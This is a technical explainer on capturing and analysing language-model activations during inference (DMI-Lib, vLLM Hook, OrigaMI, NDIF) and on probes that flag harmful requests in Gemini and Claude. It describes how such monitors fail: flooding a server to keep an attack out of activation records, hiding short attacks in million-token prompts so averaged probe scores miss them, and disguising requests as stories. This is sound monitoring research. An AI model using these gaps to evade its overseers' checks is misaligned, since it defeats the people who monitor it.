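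The 41 KB in the ring don't include the request names or token positions. Adding them on the GPU would involve the CPU in the middle of the step. But the CPU already has the list of requests in the batch and the order in which the HookPoints will run before the step begins, so DMI-Lib puts a description of each expected tensor in a separate queue in host memory. In the example, the description would label the first three rows as A's prompt, the fourth as B's token and the fifth as C's. DMI-Lib matches the first tensor to leave the ring with the first description in the queue, and so on. This is fast, but one missing entry would give every later tensor the wrong label.

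A program on the CPU checks for finished tensors and sends them over PCIe in groups, because many small transfers would be slow. The tensors arrive in pinned memory, a part of host memory that the operating system can't move and that the GPU can write to directly. Pinned memory is limited, so a second program soon moves the data to ordinary memory. DMI-Lib then restores each tensor's shape, splits it by request, and writes the pieces to a ClickHouse database. All of this happens while the GPU works on later steps.

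The ring uses GPU memory that could otherwise serve users' requests. With a 2 GB ring on an 80 GB H100, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could handle 116 requests at once, compared with 124 without DMI-Lib.

In one demonstration, Yu and colleagues used the stored data to train smaller models to imitate a model with 8 billion weights. A smaller model with half as many layers scored 52.2% on a commonsense test when trained on the large model's outputs alone, and 55.1% when also trained on the captured states.

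### Models split across several GPUs

If a model is too large for one GPU, each GPU runs its own copy of DMI-Lib, with its own ring and CPU programs. The GPUs exchange no messages about the captured data. Each record has a tag that identifies its GPU, and the analyst combines the records later.

With tensor parallelism over four GPUs, for example, each GPU holds 3,584 of the 14,336 numbers in the small Llama model's wide feed-forward vector. The analyst joins the four pieces in the order of their tags. In the most common form of tensor parallelism, every GPU also has a full copy of the residual stream, so recording it on all four would store the same numbers four times. The GPUs compute some partial results that they later add together. If a hook reads these before the addition, the analyst has to add the pieces rather than join them.

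Yu and colleagues measured an overhead of 1.7 to 3.3% from DMI-Lib on the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model with tensor parallelism. Moving from one GPU to four made the model 2.22 times as fast with DMI-Lib and 2.25 times as fast without it. Each GPU normally has its own PCIe link, so adding GPUs also adds bandwidth for captured data, as long as the host can keep up.

### Measured overhead

The main offline tests used one H100 and models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. Each model answered 500 requests from collections of real chatbot conversations. In the lighter test, the methods recorded one vector per layer and the model's final outputs, using 34 to 42 hooks. The heavier test used seven hooks per layer, 224 to 280 in total. NNsight, which appears in the table, is a Python library for inspecting and changing a model's internal states.

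| Method | Overhead with 34–42 hooks | Overhead with 224–280 hooks |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 1.0–3.3% | 0.4–6.8% |
| Hugging Face with a rewritten generation loop | 20.0–42.5% | Not possible |
| PyTorch hooks | 29–39% on average | 34.0–59.8% |
| NNsight | 21.4–57.2% | 54.1–71.2% |

The slower methods may lengthen a run by more than their reported percentages. The project's page, ProjectDMX's *DMI*, plots the offline results as throughput (work done per second) relative to a run without capture. If the percentages are losses of throughput, a 71.2% loss makes a run take about three and a half times as long. DMI-Lib's worst result, 6.8%, would make it only about 7% longer.

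In the online tests, Yu and colleagues sent requests to a vLLM server at random moments, at average rates from 1 to 256 a second, while the server copied the hidden states from every layer to host memory. (A hidden state is the vector that a layer passes on, usually the residual stream.) Up to 16 requests a second, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per generated token. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, this time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. They put the average overhead at about 6% under moderate traffic. They report medians, so a few users could still wait much longer.

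They also tested vLLM Hook, IBM's plug-in for reading and changing internal states in vLLM. Even at one request a second, generating a token took five to eight times as long as on a server without the plug-in. The median wait for the first token was 152 to 252 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in. The paper reports this as 10 to 15 times as long, but 252 is only about seven times 34. The plug-in waited for every copy to finish and prevented the server from using CUDA graphs.

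The same plug-in can add little delay when it collects less data. In IBM's *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) used it to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. On an 8-billion-weight model, detection increased the running time from 1.060 to 1.072 seconds, or about 1%. Asking the language model itself to check the prompt added 9%. The detector needs attention data from only selected parts of the model, whereas the Maryland test copied a vector from every layer. The paper also describes a mode that saves only the last token's state, whose delay doesn't grow with the length of the prompt.

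The Maryland result is for an early version of vLLM Hook. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewritten version that captures internal states inside the CUDA graph by default, as DMI-Lib does. The paper describes the resulting delay during generation as small but gives no measurements, so it isn't clear whether vLLM Hook or DMI-Lib is now faster.

The other engine in the comparison, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, has a debugging option for saving internal tensors. With this option on, it took 9.3 milliseconds per token on the 4-billion-weight model at one request a second. The figure without capture, 4.5 milliseconds, comes from vLLM, so the gap includes any difference in speed between the engines. The debugging option alone could add more or less time than the gap suggests.

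vLLM has since gained its own way to save hidden states. As Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains, it reuses a feature built for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. The server loads a dummy draft model that does no drafting. It only stores the large model's hidden states in the memory normally used for keys and values, and another part of vLLM then writes them to disk. Four layers of an 8,000-token text take up 268 MB at a width of 4,096. The first version made the model wait for the disk and saved only the prompt. The current documentation, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, describes background writing and an option to save generated tokens too. But the server can't split long prompts into chunks while the feature is on, which servers often do to keep other users from waiting.

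ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares the two on prompt processing with the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on an A100. DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM. As the number of prompts processed at once increased from one to 32, DMI-Lib's overhead fell from 14.0% to 2.7%, while vLLM's rose from 20.4% to 41.7%. These overheads don't include permanent storage.

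All the overhead figures for DMI-Lib come from its own developers, and the best independent evidence is about competing methods. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) compares a different system, built at the Technion, with NNsight and TransformerLens, another library for studying internal states. Changing the activations at one layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama model increased the average time between tokens by 154% with NNsight, 443% with TransformerLens and 1.2% with the Technion system, which works inside the CUDA graph. Blum and colleagues didn't test DMI-Lib, but their results support its main design choice.

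Nobody has published results for DMI-Lib on models above 14 billion weights. The link to the host may be less of a problem for these models because they produce less data per operation. The small Llama model produces about 16 KB of residual vectors for every billion operations in its forward pass, while the 405-billion-weight model produces about 5 KB. This advantage is smaller for models that use only some of their weights for each token.

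### When the link is full

If the link is always too slow, a buffer of any size only delays the slowdown. Suppose the hooks produce 100 GB a second and the link carries 50 GB a second. A 2 GB ring fills in 0.04 seconds and an 8 GB ring in 0.16 seconds. With either ring, the GPU then has to wait for space and can run at only half its normal speed.

Yu and colleagues created such an overload with a test that only processed prompts, because this produces data fastest. The overhead was 13 to 32% with a small set of hooks and 575 to 726% with all 325, which included hooks for attention weights. Larger rings only delayed the slowdown. PyTorch hooks had a slightly higher overhead, at 807%.

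By default, DMI-Lib keeps everything. When the ring is nearly full, the model waits for it to empty before starting the next step. This is the right choice for a researcher who needs a complete record and has no users waiting.

An operator who can't accept the delay can choose fewer hooks, but has to do so before the run starts. DMI-Lib leaves unused hooks out of the CUDA graph, so they take no time. In a test that varied the set of hooks, DMI-Lib's overhead stayed between 0.4% and 16.9%, while that of PyTorch hooks rose from 28% to 300%.

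The other option is to record only some of the requests. Before each step, DMI-Lib writes a list of requests to keep, and the copying kernel skips the rest. The list can change at every step without a new CUDA graph. In the overload test, this filtering reduced the overhead from 692% to 55.8% of the job's running time without capture.

Those two figures also give a rough idea of how much data was lost. The full capture took 7.9 times as long as normal, and the reduced one took 1.56 times as long. If the link was busy throughout the full capture, it could have carried at most a fifth as much data during the reduced one.

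The researchers kept the database in memory for these comparisons, so disk speed did not limit the results. In a separate test with 640 short requests, writing the database to disk increased the running time from 384 to 403 seconds, or by less than 5%. But that run probably produced less than 1 GB of data a second. A full PCIe link delivers about four times as much data as a single flash drive can accept, so storage could become the bottleneck at that rate.

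The server may also need the link for its own work. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes how vLLM can move keys and values to host memory when the GPU is full, so that it doesn't have to recompute them if the user returns. For the small Llama model, the keys and values for an 8,000-token conversation take up about 1 GB, which takes 16 milliseconds to send over an otherwise empty link. Captured data travel in the same direction and can slow this transfer. DMI-Lib now has a scheduler that gives the server's own transfers priority, and ProjectDMX plans to extend it to more types of traffic.

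### What dropped requests do to the evidence

DMI-Lib has two built-in rules for choosing which requests to drop. One drops the newest requests first, because the older ones are more likely to finish soon and leave a complete record. The other gives priority to requests that match a pattern, such as a certain opening phrase or identifier.

Keeping the oldest requests doesn't give a random sample. Suppose a new request arrives every 50 steps and most take 400 steps, so that eight are running at any time, and the link has room for four. If the rule applies at every step, a 400-step request is among the four oldest only during its last 200 steps, so the record contains only the second half of its answer. A request that finishes in 150 steps never appears in the record. Neither does any prompt, because the server processes a prompt when the request is newest. The record would therefore lack the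 states that a monitor needs to detect harmful prompts.

The losses also depend on traffic. The link can carry everything at quiet times, so requests from those hours are overrepresented in the record. An attacker who floods the server with requests could overload the link and keep most of the attack out of the record.

An analyst who ignores these losses can reach badly wrong conclusions. Suppose a server handles 1,000 requests, keeps the internal states from 200, and finds a suspicious activation in 10 of those. If the 200 were a random sample, the rate for all requests would probably be between 2% and 8%. If the server chose them by age, the other 800 could be very different, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 1%, if none of them had the activation, to 81%, if all of them did.

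The operator can set up the second rule to produce a random sample. For example, the server could assign each request a random identifier and prioritize requests whose identifier ends in 7. These would make up about a tenth of all requests, whatever their length or time of arrival, and they remain a fair sample as long as the link has room for all of them. The analyst can look through the other captured requests for interesting cases but shouldn't use them to estimate rates.

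In either case, the analyst needs a list of what was dropped and when. The list takes one bit per request per step, far less than the activations. Without it, the analyst can't tell a missing record from a request that never happened.

Faults can also cause data to go missing. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) points out that replaying a CUDA graph runs no Python, so a probe that has silently stopped working looks just like one that is working. To detect this, the project counts captures on both the CPU and the GPU and compares the totals with the expected number. It found eight types of error that could silently corrupt the results.

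The server may reuse an older compiled version of the model that has no capture code. DMI-Lib's instructions for vLLM avoid this by turning off the cache of compiled versions. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a safety monitor that instead adds its capture settings to the cache key. If the capture doesn't run for a request, the monitor treats this as a failure and the user gets a standard refusal. This is sensible for a safety check but too strict for a research project that can accept a few gaps.

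### Attention weights that never reach memory

Some internal states can't be copied. Most servers compute attention with FlashAttention, which processes a text in blocks and keeps only running totals. For each token, it computes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values, with weights that add up to 1. It can't calculate the final weights until it has processed every block, and by then it has discarded the numbers from the earlier ones. The complete set of weights therefore never exists in the GPU's main memory, so a HookPoint can't copy it.

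The simplest solution is to switch to an older, slower way of computing attention. Yu and colleagues did this to record every attention weight of a 600-million-parameter model for one sentence of 17 tokens. They found a head that attends back to the first occurrence of a repeated name, a pattern already known from earlier research. The record covered 28 layers, with 16 heads per layer and 17 × 17 weights per head, or about 129,000 numbers. A text of 17,000 tokens would produce a record a million times larger, about 260 GB at 2 bytes per number.

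Ko and colleagues instead save the queries and keys, the vectors used to compute attention weights, and recompute the weights for a few heads afterwards. Their example settings list 41 heads and save only the last token's query. This works well when the heads a detector needs are already known.

OrigaMI includes FlashInspect, a modified version of FlashAttention that keeps only the attention weights above a chosen limit. It can discard a token as soon as its share of the total falls below the limit, because that share can only shrink as more tokens are added. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the first block has two tokens with raw scores of 4 and 1. Their shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the kernel keeps the first and discards the second. The next block has scores of 10 and 5, which brings the total to 20. Their shares are 0.5 and 0.25, so the kernel keeps only the token with a score of 10. At the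 end, the kernel checks the tokens it kept against the final total. The first token's share has fallen to 4/20 = 0.2, so the kernel discards it and outputs a single token with a weight of 0.5.

The weights add up to 1, so at most three can be above 0.3 and at most 100 above 0.01. The output therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. The kernel needs extra room for candidates that it later rejects, and if this runs out, it marks the output as incomplete. Blum and colleagues never saw that happen. On texts of 16,000 tokens, FlashInspect increased the average time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for computing the weights a second time.

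FlashInspect can't show attention that is spread thinly over many tokens. If a head divides its attention evenly between 4,000 tokens, each token gets a weight of 0.00025, so a recording threshold of 0.01 excludes them all. An analyst could mistake the empty record for a sign that the head was hardly active.

Even a hook that works can slightly change the values a model computes. Servers often combine several operations into one kernel, which can hold intermediate results at 32-bit precision. A hook between two of these operations forces the kernel to write the intermediate result to memory, usually in the 16-bit format bf16. Suppose this result is 1.003 and the next operation multiplies it by 100. Normally the answer is 100.3, which bf16 rounds to 100.5. With the hook, 1.003 is rounded to 1 before the multiplication, so the answer is 100.

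Yu and colleagues checked this on the 600-million-weight model in vLLM. Most hooks left the output exactly the same, but those on queries and keys changed it in bf16. At 32-bit precision, no hook changed the output. Analysts need the query and key hooks to recompute attention weights later, but with those hooks on in bf16, the model may occasionally choose a different token from the one users get. The test covered only one small model.

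### Shrinking the data before they leave the GPU

DMI-Lib sends out raw tensors and leaves all the reduction to programs on the host, unlike most in-situ analysis. Other recent systems reduce the data before sending it, which removes most of the load on the link.

*STONIC* (2026) describes a study of the values that models express. For each response, the study keeps four vectors per layer: the states at the last prompt token, the first output token and the last output token, and the average over the whole output. For the small Llama model, these would take about 1 MB per response regardless of length, compared with 262 MB for all the residual vectors of a 1,000-token response.

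*GateWatch* (2026) goes further and reduces each hidden state to a set of yes-or-no values as soon as its layer has run. Each value records whether one feature of a sparse autoencoder is active, and several monitors can use the same values. The server never stores the hidden states for later.

OrigaMI also runs its analysis on the GPU and usually sends only a few bytes per request to the host. Blum and colleagues tested it on models with up to 123 billion weights, far larger than any in the DMI-Lib tests. OrigaMI reduced throughput by an average of 1.8% across nine methods for reading or changing activations.

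Heavier analysis slows inference more and uses more GPU memory, even if it sends out little data. Running a sparse autoencoder on one layer increased the time between tokens by 3 to 9%, and running one on each of five layers increased it by 14 to 43%. In a test on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, five autoencoders also took up 11.5 GB of memory on each of four GPUs, which left less for users' requests.

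An operator may therefore want to run such an analysis only when a trigger fires. Changing what a normal vLLM server captures means restarting it, which took 28 seconds for the 8-billion-weight Llama model and 60 seconds for larger ones. Restarting also discards the stored keys and values of every request in progress. OrigaMI can switch parts of the CUDA graph on and off between steps in microseconds, and use the memory of an inactive autoencoder for users' requests. But to reclaim that memory when the researchers switched the five autoencoders back on, the server had to interrupt 15 of the roughly 50 requests it was running.

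## Running researchers' code beside a shared model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US service led by Northeastern University, lets outside researchers choose which analyses run on its inference servers, a decision usually made by a server's operator. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop using NNsight, one of the libraries in the earlier speed comparisons, and sends it to machines that already hold the model. The experiment runs there, and only the requested results come back.

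NDIF's developers wanted to make very large models easier to study. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveys 184 papers on the internals of open models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. Much better open models existed, but a model with 530 billion weights needs about 1 TB of GPU memory, which few research groups have.

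### From Python code to a forward pass

Suppose a researcher has found a direction v in the residual stream of the small Llama model that seems to indicate computer code. To measure how far each token's activation points in that direction, the researcher could write:

```
with model.trace(text, remote=True):
    h = model.model.layers[9].output[0]
    score = (h @ v.to(h)).save()
```

The first line specifies the text and sends the job to NDIF. The second selects the residual stream after the tenth layer (Python indexing starts at zero). The third takes the dot product of each token's activation with v and marks the results to be returned.

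The laptop doesn't need the model's weights, because NNsight loads an outline containing only the names and shapes of the model's parts. In the 2024 design, NNsight records the indented lines as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph links each operation to the values it needs. Here, it starts at the output of the tenth layer, continues to the dot product and ends with a saved result. A graph can also feed a value back into the model to change later computation. It can't contain a loop, so a change to layer 5 can't depend on the output of layer 10 in the same forward pass.

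The researcher can check the graph before sending it. NNsight runs the operations on fake tensors, which have a shape and a number format but no contents. If v has 4,000 numbers instead of 4,096, the error appears on the laptop. This check can't detect a request that is valid but names the wrong layer.

NNsight then sends the graph to the server as text. The server attaches hooks to the parts of the model that the graph uses and starts the forward pass. When the tenth layer finishes, its hook passes the output to the graph, the server computes the dot products, and the forward pass continues to the next layer. The server deletes each intermediate value after the last operation that uses it, and removes the hooks at the end.

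Newer versions of NNsight run the researcher's code directly. According to an NNsight guide, the code runs in a separate thread, which waits at each request for an activation until the model has computed it. An experiment can therefore use ordinary if statements, for example to change a later layer only when an earlier activation is large. But the code has to request layers in the order the model runs them. If it requests layer 5 and then layer 2, it will fail or wait forever, because layer 2 has already run.

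### How much data comes back

The table compares the researcher's request with downloading the full vectors, for a million tokens at 2 bytes per number. The times assume a 60 MB/s connection, the speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests.

| Returned data | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama, one layer, full vectors | 8.2 GB | 2.3 minutes |
| Small Llama, one layer, one number per token | 2 MB | 0.03 seconds |
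| 405-billion-weight Llama, all layers, full vectors | 4.1 TB | 19 hours |
| 405-billion-weight Llama, all layers, one number per token and layer | 252 MB | 4 seconds |

Returning dot products instead of the full vectors h shrinks the download by a factor equal to the model's width, which is 4,096 for the small model and 16,384 for the large one. Sending v takes only 8 KB per layer for the small model. But NNsight returns whatever the researcher marks, so marking h instead of the dot products would download every vector.

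Researchers can also combine several forward passes into a session, which the server treats as one request. Later passes can use values from earlier ones without sending them to the laptop and back. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues train a small set of extra weights on the server and download them when training ends. A linear probe trained this way would be only about 16 KB.

### Sharing a model safely

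NDIF keeps one loaded copy of each model, and users take turns running experiments on it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated 1 to 100 users requesting the output of a random layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama model. As the number of users grew, the median response time rose roughly in proportion, and individual times varied more.

The researchers planned to combine several users' texts in one batch and give each experiment access only to its own rows. *vLLM-Lens*, a competing tool, can already apply several analyses within a batch. Its developers found intervention graphs hard to debug.

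Users can change activations during their own forward passes, but they can't permanently change the shared model. They can't access its weights directly either, and work with a copy instead. NDIF also restricts users to models they have permission to download. To submit a job, they need the model's outline from Hugging Face, where the model's owner controls access. Closed commercial models such as GPT-4 are not available.

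The graph was important to the original safety argument because it limited users to operations that NNsight supports. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, instead lets researchers attach any code to a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered this unsafe for users sharing one copy of a model, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy. NNsight now runs users' code directly, so the graph no longer limits what they can run, and safety depends on how well the server restricts their code.

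Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes researchers modifying a hosted model "without taking custody of the underlying model". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that companies could offer similar access to closed models while keeping the weights secret. The companies would have to limit what users can download. A linear layer with 4,096 inputs computes y = Wx, so someone who obtains x and y for 4,096 sufficiently different tokens can solve for W, at least approximately. Doing this for every linear layer would recover most of the model.

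### Speed and available models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on a research machine with four H100s. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. For example, patching from a prompt about the Colosseum into one about the Louvre can change the predicted city from Paris to Rome.

| | Own machine | NDIF |
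|---|---|---|
| Preparing the 8-billion-weight Llama | 6.0 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| One patching run | 0.33 seconds | 1.00 seconds |
| Preparing the 70-billion-weight Llama | 43.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| One patching run | 1.99 seconds | 2.37 seconds |

NDIF saves time because the model is already loaded, but each run takes longer. For the larger model, using the research machine takes less total time after about 114 separate runs. Researchers using that machine still have to find four H100s, and the comparison leaves out any time spent waiting for other NDIF users.

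Petals spreads a model's layers across volunteers' computers. In tests, it was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary inference but much slower for patching, because each change requires sending activations to the researcher's machine and back.

NDIF lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among its models. These date from 2024 and early 2025, so the service doesn't fully close the gap between the models researchers study and the best open ones. NDIF says it has one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40s each. At 2 bytes per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 model would take up 810 GB of the H200 server's roughly 1.1 TB of GPU memory. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for education and research, but users need a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can run the software on their own machines.

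### What each GPU holds

Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on one GPU, so NDIF uses tensor parallelism to split each layer across several. The table adds other quantities to the earlier example of the small Llama model split across four GPUs.

| Quantity | On each GPU | How to get the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | All 4,096 numbers | Read any one GPU |
| Queries and attention weights | 8 of 32 heads | Join the pieces |
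| Wide feed-forward vector | 3,584 of 14,336 numbers | Join the pieces |
| Attention or feed-forward output, before the GPUs combine results | A partial sum for each of 4,096 numbers | Add the partial sums |
| Scores for the next token | Often 32,000 of 128,000 | Join the pieces |

One GPU's partial sum can be far from the true value. If the four GPUs hold 5, −4, 1 and −1 for one coordinate, the true value is their total, 1, but code that reads only the first GPU would get 5.

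NDIF sends the full graph to every GPU. When an experiment needs a tensor that is divided among the GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces, runs the experiment on the complete tensor and divides the result again. Researchers can therefore write the same code as for a single GPU, but gathering sends data over the links between GPUs. A dot product with a direction doesn't require gathering the tensor, because each GPU could compute the dot product of its 3,584 numbers with the matching part of the direction, and adding the four results would give the same answer.

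### Decoding after generation

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system designed for models split this way. It uses the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an activation from that layer, giving a score for every token in the vocabulary.

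The system records three activations per layer for each generated token: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the output of the whole layer. It converts them to token scores only after the answer is complete. For 1,500 tokens from the 70-billion-weight Llama model, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, one type of activation takes

1,500 tokens × 80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes = 1.97 GB,

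or 5.9 GB for all three. Keeping scores for a vocabulary of 128,000 would take about 92 GB, nearly half the memory of the four 48 GB GPUs in the tests. The model's weights already take up 140 GB.

Computing the scores during generation would be slow even if the system discarded most of them immediately. The output matrix has about a billion weights, so scoring 240 activations per token takes about 500 billion operations, compared with 140 billion for the forward pass. Scoring each activation as it appears would also require reading the 2.1 GB matrix 240 times per token. If the system waits until the answer is complete, it can score all 1,500 tokens for one layer and activation type together, so it needs about 240 reads for the whole answer instead of 360,000.

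It then keeps only the few highest-scoring tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The ranking stays correct, but a layer that gives every token a low probability can appear to strongly favor one. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 2%, 1% and 1%, the output shows them as 50%, 25% and 25%.

The same system can steer a model by adding a vector to the attention output. With tensor parallelism across four GPUs, the vector is added four times if every GPU adds it before they combine their partial sums. In tests on multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, stronger steering produced steadily larger shifts towards the target answer. Steering worked best around layer 35 of the 70-billion-weight model and much less well in early layers.

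Desai and colleagues report these average generation speeds:

| Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.0 |

On the 8-billion-weight model, the system was up to 41 times as fast as the researchers' own version of an earlier tool, which generated 0.6 tokens a second. Most of that gain probably comes from avoiding the older tool's repeated forward passes. The paper claims that capture doesn't slow generation, but it gives no speeds without capture. Four of these GPUs can read weights fast enough to generate nearly 200 tokens a second with this model, so something in the software is causing a large delay.

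Other details cast doubt on the results. The abstract gives speeds of 20 to 100 tokens a second, but the highest average in the table is 28.5. The abstract also claims up to seven times lower memory use, but no table of measurements supports this. The caption of the speed table still includes an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results. The steering results list layers 35 and 62 for a model with 32 layers. The reasons for decoding after generation are sound whatever the exact speeds, but the measurements need independent confirmation.

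### Questions about past traffic

Running the analysis beside the model largely removes the storage problem for questions that researchers can ask on demand. The model regenerates the activations from the researcher's text, and the server can discard them once the analysis finishes. For the 405-billion-weight Llama model, a forward pass over a million tokens takes about 34 GPU-minutes at 400 trillion operations a second, or $3.40 at the Amazon price used for the Gemma Scope estimate. Storing the residual vectors from every layer for those tokens would cost about $2.50 a day, so storage is cheaper only if researchers reuse the same text about once a day or more.

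Running researchers' code beside a shared model doesn't record what happened in earlier conversations. If an operator learns that a model gave someone dangerous advice last week, investigators need the saved conversation, the same weights, and any steering vectors or other changes that were active at the time.

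## Scoring requests with probes during inference

An operator can look for dangerous advice while the model is still answering, instead of investigating it a week later. A probe can score each activation as soon as the model computes it, and the server can then overwrite that activation. Google has put such probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has tested a similar system on a month of Claude's traffic.

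### One number per token

A linear probe takes the dot product of an activation x with its learned weights w and adds an offset b:

s = w · x + b

The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score s to a probability. For an activation (1, 0.5, 2), weights (2, −1, 0.5) and an offset of −1, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, so the probability is 82%.

At a width of 4,096, the probe needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,200 operations. The small Llama model's forward pass takes about two million times as many per token. The score takes up 2 bytes instead of the activation's 8,192. Only the score has to leave the GPU, so the link to the host is no longer a bottleneck.

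Researchers train a probe on texts that they have labelled harmful or harmless, adjusting w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. Unlike a least-squares probe, this type needs the individual activations for training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used 3,175 training prompts and recommend storing the activations on disk, because their probes read only one layer. If each prompt had 10,000 tokens, the activations from one layer of a model with a width of 4,096 would take up 260 GB. Anthropic's probes read every layer, and storing those activations for a 32-layer model would take 8.3 TB. Its researchers generate the activations during training instead of storing them.

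### Combining scores over a long conversation

Probes produce thousands of scores for a long conversation, but the operator needs one decision. The table shows five ways to combine the scores. Some of these probes have several heads, each of which scores the tokens differently.

| Method | Result | Numbers to keep per request |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all scores | 2 |
| Moving average | Highest value of an average that favours recent tokens | 2 |
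| Attention | Average in which the probe gives some tokens more weight | 2 per head |
| MultiMax | Sum of each head's highest score | 1 per head |
| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens in a row | About 20 per head |

The mean fails when the harmful part is a small fraction of the prompt. Suppose ten tokens score 5 and the rest score −1. In a 20-token prompt, the mean is 2. In a million-token prompt, it is almost exactly −1, so the attack looks like ordinary text.

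Using the highest score avoids this problem but gives longer texts more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in 10 million scores above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and a million-token prompt has a 9.5% chance.

A moving average keeps most isolated spikes from setting off the alarm. Each new value is half the latest score plus half the previous average. If ordinary tokens score −2 and the threshold is 2, a single token with a score of 4 raises the average only to 1. If the next token also scores 4, the average rises to 2.5 and sets off the alarm.

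An attention probe learns which tokens to count most. It computes two numbers for each token, a value v and an importance a, and its output is

A = Σ e^(a) v / Σ e^(a)

Kramár and colleagues show that keeping two running numbers, the total weight Z and the current average A, is enough to do this without going back over the whole conversation for every new token. Suppose Z is 4 and A is 1, and a new token has a weight of 6 and a value of 5. The total weight becomes 10 and the average becomes 1 + (6/10) × (5 − 1) = 3.4. A server can also process a long prompt in pieces and merge the Z and A from each piece.

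Even an attention probe can miss a short attack in a very long prompt. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have 403 times the weight of an ordinary token. They account for 80% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.4% in a million-token prompt.

### Google's tests with million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the training prompts were short, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The activations from a whole set of long prompts don't fit in the processors' memory at once.

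The long test prompts were mostly public computer code and were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. Some contained a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or before the last block of code. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised harmful requests as stories.

| Detector | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
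|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% |
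| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Consistent with the examples above, the mean and attention probes missed most of the long attacks. The moving average and MultiMax caught nearly all of them but flagged far more harmless long prompts. The moving average also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security. Rolling attention did well on both long attacks and harmless long prompts without training on either, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further tests.

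AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently found the idea behind MultiMax. Its final design flagged the fewest harmless short prompts of any detector in the table. The search used some long prompts to choose between designs, so this result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the result for rolling attention.

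Some of the differences are based on few examples. The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, of which the rolling probe missed 7 and Gemini Flash missed 14. The results for disguised attacks come from 431 prompts, so it is fairly clear that Flash recognises them better than the rolling probe does.

To rank the detectors, the researchers took a weighted average of each one's error rates, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They report 2.04% for Flash, 2.64% for the rolling attention probe and 3.71% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for rolling attention, so the individual rates are a safer guide than the averages. In both sets of averages, the probe is somewhat less accurate than Flash, but it costs less than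 a ten-thousandth as much.

Using a probe and Flash together can work better than using either alone. The operator sets two thresholds for the probe's score. The server accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper one as attacks, and sends the rest to Flash. When Flash classified about 8% of the prompts, the combined error was lower than for Flash or the probe alone. A combination that used Flash less often still beat Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

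According to Kramár and colleagues, these findings informed the probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, not from that deployment. They also cover only what users send, so they don't show whether a probe could catch a harmful answer while the model is still generating it.

### Anthropic's probe and second classifier

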